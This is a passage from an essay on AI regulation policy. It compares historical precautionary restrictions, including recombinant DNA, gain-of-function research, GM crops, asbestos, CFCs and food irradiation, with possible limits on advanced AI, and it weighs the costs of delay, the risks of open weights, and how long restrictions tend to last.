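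Experiments continued under these rules and produced evidence that the danger was small. The National Library of Medicine's *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* is about exempting experiments with the most common laboratory strain, and dates a revised set of rules to January 1979. Political pressure slowed some revisions, but the NIH relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

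*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that researchers had by then carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody had documented a public health hazard. In hindsight, the alarm was largely false, and the response to it did little harm. Berg thinks the response also earned the public's trust, which helped scientists avoid restrictive national legislation.

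### Viruses, crops and mirror life

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might become more dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident or delayed a vaccine. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

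The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that this had caused undue delay, but in 2015 the Union allowed its members to ban the growing of even approved crops, and more than half did so. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Berg points out that countries that kept such crops out of their food supply did not ban medicines made with the same techniques. One likely reason is that patients notice the benefits of a medicine, while shoppers notice little benefit from a crop that is easier to farm.

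Some of the people harmed by delay are much worse off than European shoppers. In 2000, researchers announced Golden Rice, which was engineered to reduce vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024. Regulation caused only part of the delay, because the first version contained too little of the nutrient. But vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children, and later approval cannot help those who died during the years lost to regulation and lawsuits.

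The call to halt work on mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, so immune systems and predators might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating such cells, argued that nobody should make them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away.

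This restriction would disrupt relatively little now, since no industry depends on mirror bacteria and researchers could still make individual mirror molecules for medicine. It is also easy to define, because a biochemist can tell whether a cell is a mirror cell without knowing how dangerous it is. A ban on AI models with an unmeasured capability has neither advantage. However, if people obey the mirror-life proposal, they may never learn whether the danger was real, and critics could later call it a false alarm without anyone being able to prove them wrong.

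### Asbestos and the ozone layer

The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Britain banned the last major uses of asbestos in 1999, and a ban across the European Union took effect in 2005. People who had already inhaled the fibres continued to fall ill after the bans, because the cancers asbestos causes can appear decades after exposure.

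Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978. In 1985 scientists reported a far greater loss of ozone over Antarctica than anyone had predicted, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Casper and colleagues include ozone among the debates in which industry used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

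Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times as evidence improved. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, so the harm is reversible, but only over several generations. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made it harder to profit by staying out. An agreement to limit AI would need a similar incentive, perhaps access to advanced chips.

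The European Environment Agency suggests that governments often act late because prevention places visible, short-term burdens on identifiable people, while the harm from inaction is spread more widely and usually comes later. Restricting AI could reverse part of this pattern. If a patient dies because a restriction delayed a cure that AI would have helped find, no one will know that the restriction mattered.

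### How many alarms were false?

All the case studies in the agency's first volume, published in 2001, were missed dangers. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner addressed this gap in the second volume. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collects 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. Only four met their criteria, which required that a government had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist.

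| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Public alarm but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Measures against one risk might create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The ratio of 4 to 88 makes precaution look better than the evidence warrants. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4, or one in eight, were false alarms. Including another 32 disputed cases would lower that share to 6% if they all proved to be real risks, or raise it to 56% if they all proved to be false alarms.

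Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to how the original 2007 analysis classified its cases. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory estimates as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argues that such criteria would label some harmless things as real risks, which could explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that classification is partly subjective and that others might count differently.

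Another difficulty is that the list of 88 cases came from critics of regulation, so it shows how often their complaints held up, not how often precautionary rules are mistaken. The low count would be more impressive if critics chose their best examples, as one might expect, but they could list only restrictions they knew about, and nobody can list every product that companies abandoned because they expected a ban. The list also omits recombinant DNA research, although the NIH rules come close to meeting the definition of a false alarm.

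A different list gives a much higher share of false alarms, partly because it counts mistaken warnings whether or not a government acted on them. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. The valid warnings more often began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and more often appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Some warnings about AI come from such research, but they all now appear amid many others, so Mazur's pattern is little help in judging them.

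The four accepted false alarms were also very different from a halt to a technology. One was a decision to plant more corn because officials feared a crop disease would return. Another was the American vaccination campaign of 1976, which followed a swine flu outbreak among 12 soldiers. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated 40 million people, but the feared pandemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and officials stopped the campaign.

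One adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some accounts, senior officials privately rejected this because distribution would take too long. They faced the same lead-time problem as an AI regulator, and faster distribution would have let them wait for better evidence.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that people may catch unnecessary regulation quickly. That was true of the vaccination campaign, because the flu season soon showed whether the fear was justified, but much less true of the other cases. The United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after studies in rats, and dropped it only in 2000. American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and allowed no new uses of food irradiation until 1983, although it kills dangerous bacteria. These mistakes did limited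 harm because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene, but a patient waiting for a new treatment may have none.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers differ from the scientists who stopped their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Those scientists raised the alarm about their own research, relied mostly on one public funder, and had an interest in agreeing on rules before politicians imposed them. Berg doubts that the same approach would work where economic interests and deep moral disagreements are already involved. AI companies compete for revenue, and most do not depend on government grants, so a government cannot stop their work by withholding money.

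The biological cases involved hazards with a fairly definite source. Officials could ban a mineral or a chemical and expect companies to find substitutes. General-purpose AI has many uses, and although narrower AI systems could replace it for some of them, no single substitute could cover them all, so a broad restriction would sacrifice more benefits.

AI also leaves less time to correct a mistake, because some AI capabilities double within months. Governments took 13 years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which is longer than large language models have existed.

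The historical record can also mislead people about the largest risks, because every missed danger in it left enough people alive to study it. The record supports the claim that governments often act late, but it cannot show how likely AI is to cause extinction or whether a government would get a second chance.

### Published weights

A company can repair, monitor or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies that others run once it has published the weights. It can publish private weights later, so publishing too early is harder to reverse than publishing too late.

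Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, those with published weights, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a dangerous capability follows that average, the 12-month response in the earlier example would finish about eight months after open models gained the capability, even if it began the day the closed model came out. The gap for any particular capability could be longer or shorter, depending on what open developers train their models to do.

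The harm from a published model may still decline over time. If the model can find flaws in software, companies can fix those flaws, perhaps with the model's help. If it gives good advice on making a biological weapon, people cannot fix their vulnerability to that weapon in the same way, though governments can tighten controls on materials and stockpile treatments. Publishing a model is therefore a much more serious mistake for some capabilities than for others.

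Keeping all weights private prevents researchers outside the large companies from studying the models directly and gives a few firms more control over the technology. Delaying the release of weights avoids much of this harm if people use the time to test the model, but it depends on developers in every relevant country agreeing to wait.

### What delay costs

Scientists were already arguing about the harm caution could do when they met at Asilomar in 1973 to discuss laboratory safety. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale said precautions would lengthen the search for a way to control cancer, and that scientists who believed in that mission should accept some risk. The same argument now applies to AI and medicine, but a delay leads to more deaths only to the extent that AI would have sped up treatment. If hospitals lack the capacity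 to run more drug trials, for example, finding more potential drugs will not save many people until that changes.

A simple calculation shows how large these losses would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a restriction. Let *L* be the number of lives that delay costs each year, *T* the length of the delay in years, and *K* the number of people a catastrophe would kill. If the restriction lowers the probability of that catastrophe by *Δp*, it saves more lives than it costs when

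$$\Delta p > \frac{L \times T}{K}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction causes a two-year delay and that a million people die for each year of delay. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the restriction would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by only 0.025 percentage points. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million, the reduction would have to be 20 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. The calculation leaves out everything people value besides staying alive, as well as future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for preventing extinction.

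Under the formula, a restriction must also reduce the risk, which it may not do if less careful developers elsewhere continue. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews. Such standards would reduce that disadvantage, but a company also has an interest in emphasising it, because common standards would impose the same limits on its rivals.

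People can easily blame a restriction for losses it did not cause. Critics argue that a de facto halt to new American nuclear plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident left the country dependent on fossil fuels, but Hansen and Tickner answer that utilities had already lost interest because of high costs and slow growth in demand. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned projects, and between 1975 and 1978 they ordered only 11 new reactors. Anyone estimating the losses from an AI restriction would likewise have to ask how much progress would have been lost anyway to shortages of chips, money or electricity.

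Narrower measures can reduce the loss. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban might have led to more botulism. Regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, to block the reaction. Nitrite residues eventually fell to a fifth of their former level without any loss of protection. AI regulators could similarly restrict a dangerous use or feature while leaving the rest of the model available, though this is harder when nobody knows which capability is dangerous.

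Regulation also takes up the time of the people who run it. Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, estimated that the recombinant DNA controversy took a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. An agency with few technical staff could spend so much time on one AI rule that it misses another danger.

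### Whether a restriction is easier to undo

Advocates of precaution often argue that a restriction is the safer mistake because a government can lift it, while nobody can reverse an extinction or recall published weights. Opponents reply that restrictions tend to stay in place and that their victims do not come back. Past restrictions lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Restriction | Began | Lifted or eased | Duration |
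|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' halt to some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
| Flu researchers' halt to some bird flu experiments | January 2012 | January 2013 | 1 year |
| First NIH rules on recombinant DNA | July 1976 | January 1979 | 2½ years |
| US funding pause on gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years |
| European halt to approvals of modified crops | Late 1998 | May 2004 | 5½ years |
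| US halt to new approvals of food irradiation | 1968 | 1983 | 15 years |
| US warning label on saccharin | 1977 | 2000 | 23 years |

These cases are a small selection, and all the restrictions eventually ended or eased. But they show that being able to lift a limit does not determine when it will be lifted. The flu researchers planned to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year, so even a stated end date does not always hold.

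The recombinant DNA rules eased relatively quickly, partly because of conditions that a government could copy. Researchers could continue most of their experiments under containment, which produced evidence about the danger. The rules allowed amendments, which a standing committee considered. The scientists who wanted looser rules were also well organised, whereas few people campaigned for irradiated food and many shoppers did not want it.

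AI companies have more money and political influence than the supporters of irradiated food ever had, so a restriction on the most advanced models might be more likely to end too early than too late. The risk that a rule will outlast its purpose is probably greater for small developers and for uses that mainly benefit people with little influence, such as patients with rare diseases.

Lifting a restriction can be dangerous. If researchers kept improving their methods during a two-year halt to large training runs, the first models trained afterward might be far more capable than any people had studied, even if they used no more compute. A government could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps and requiring tests at each one, as the NIH did when it relaxed its containment rules in stages. But each step would take time, and people who needed the benefits would have to wait longer.
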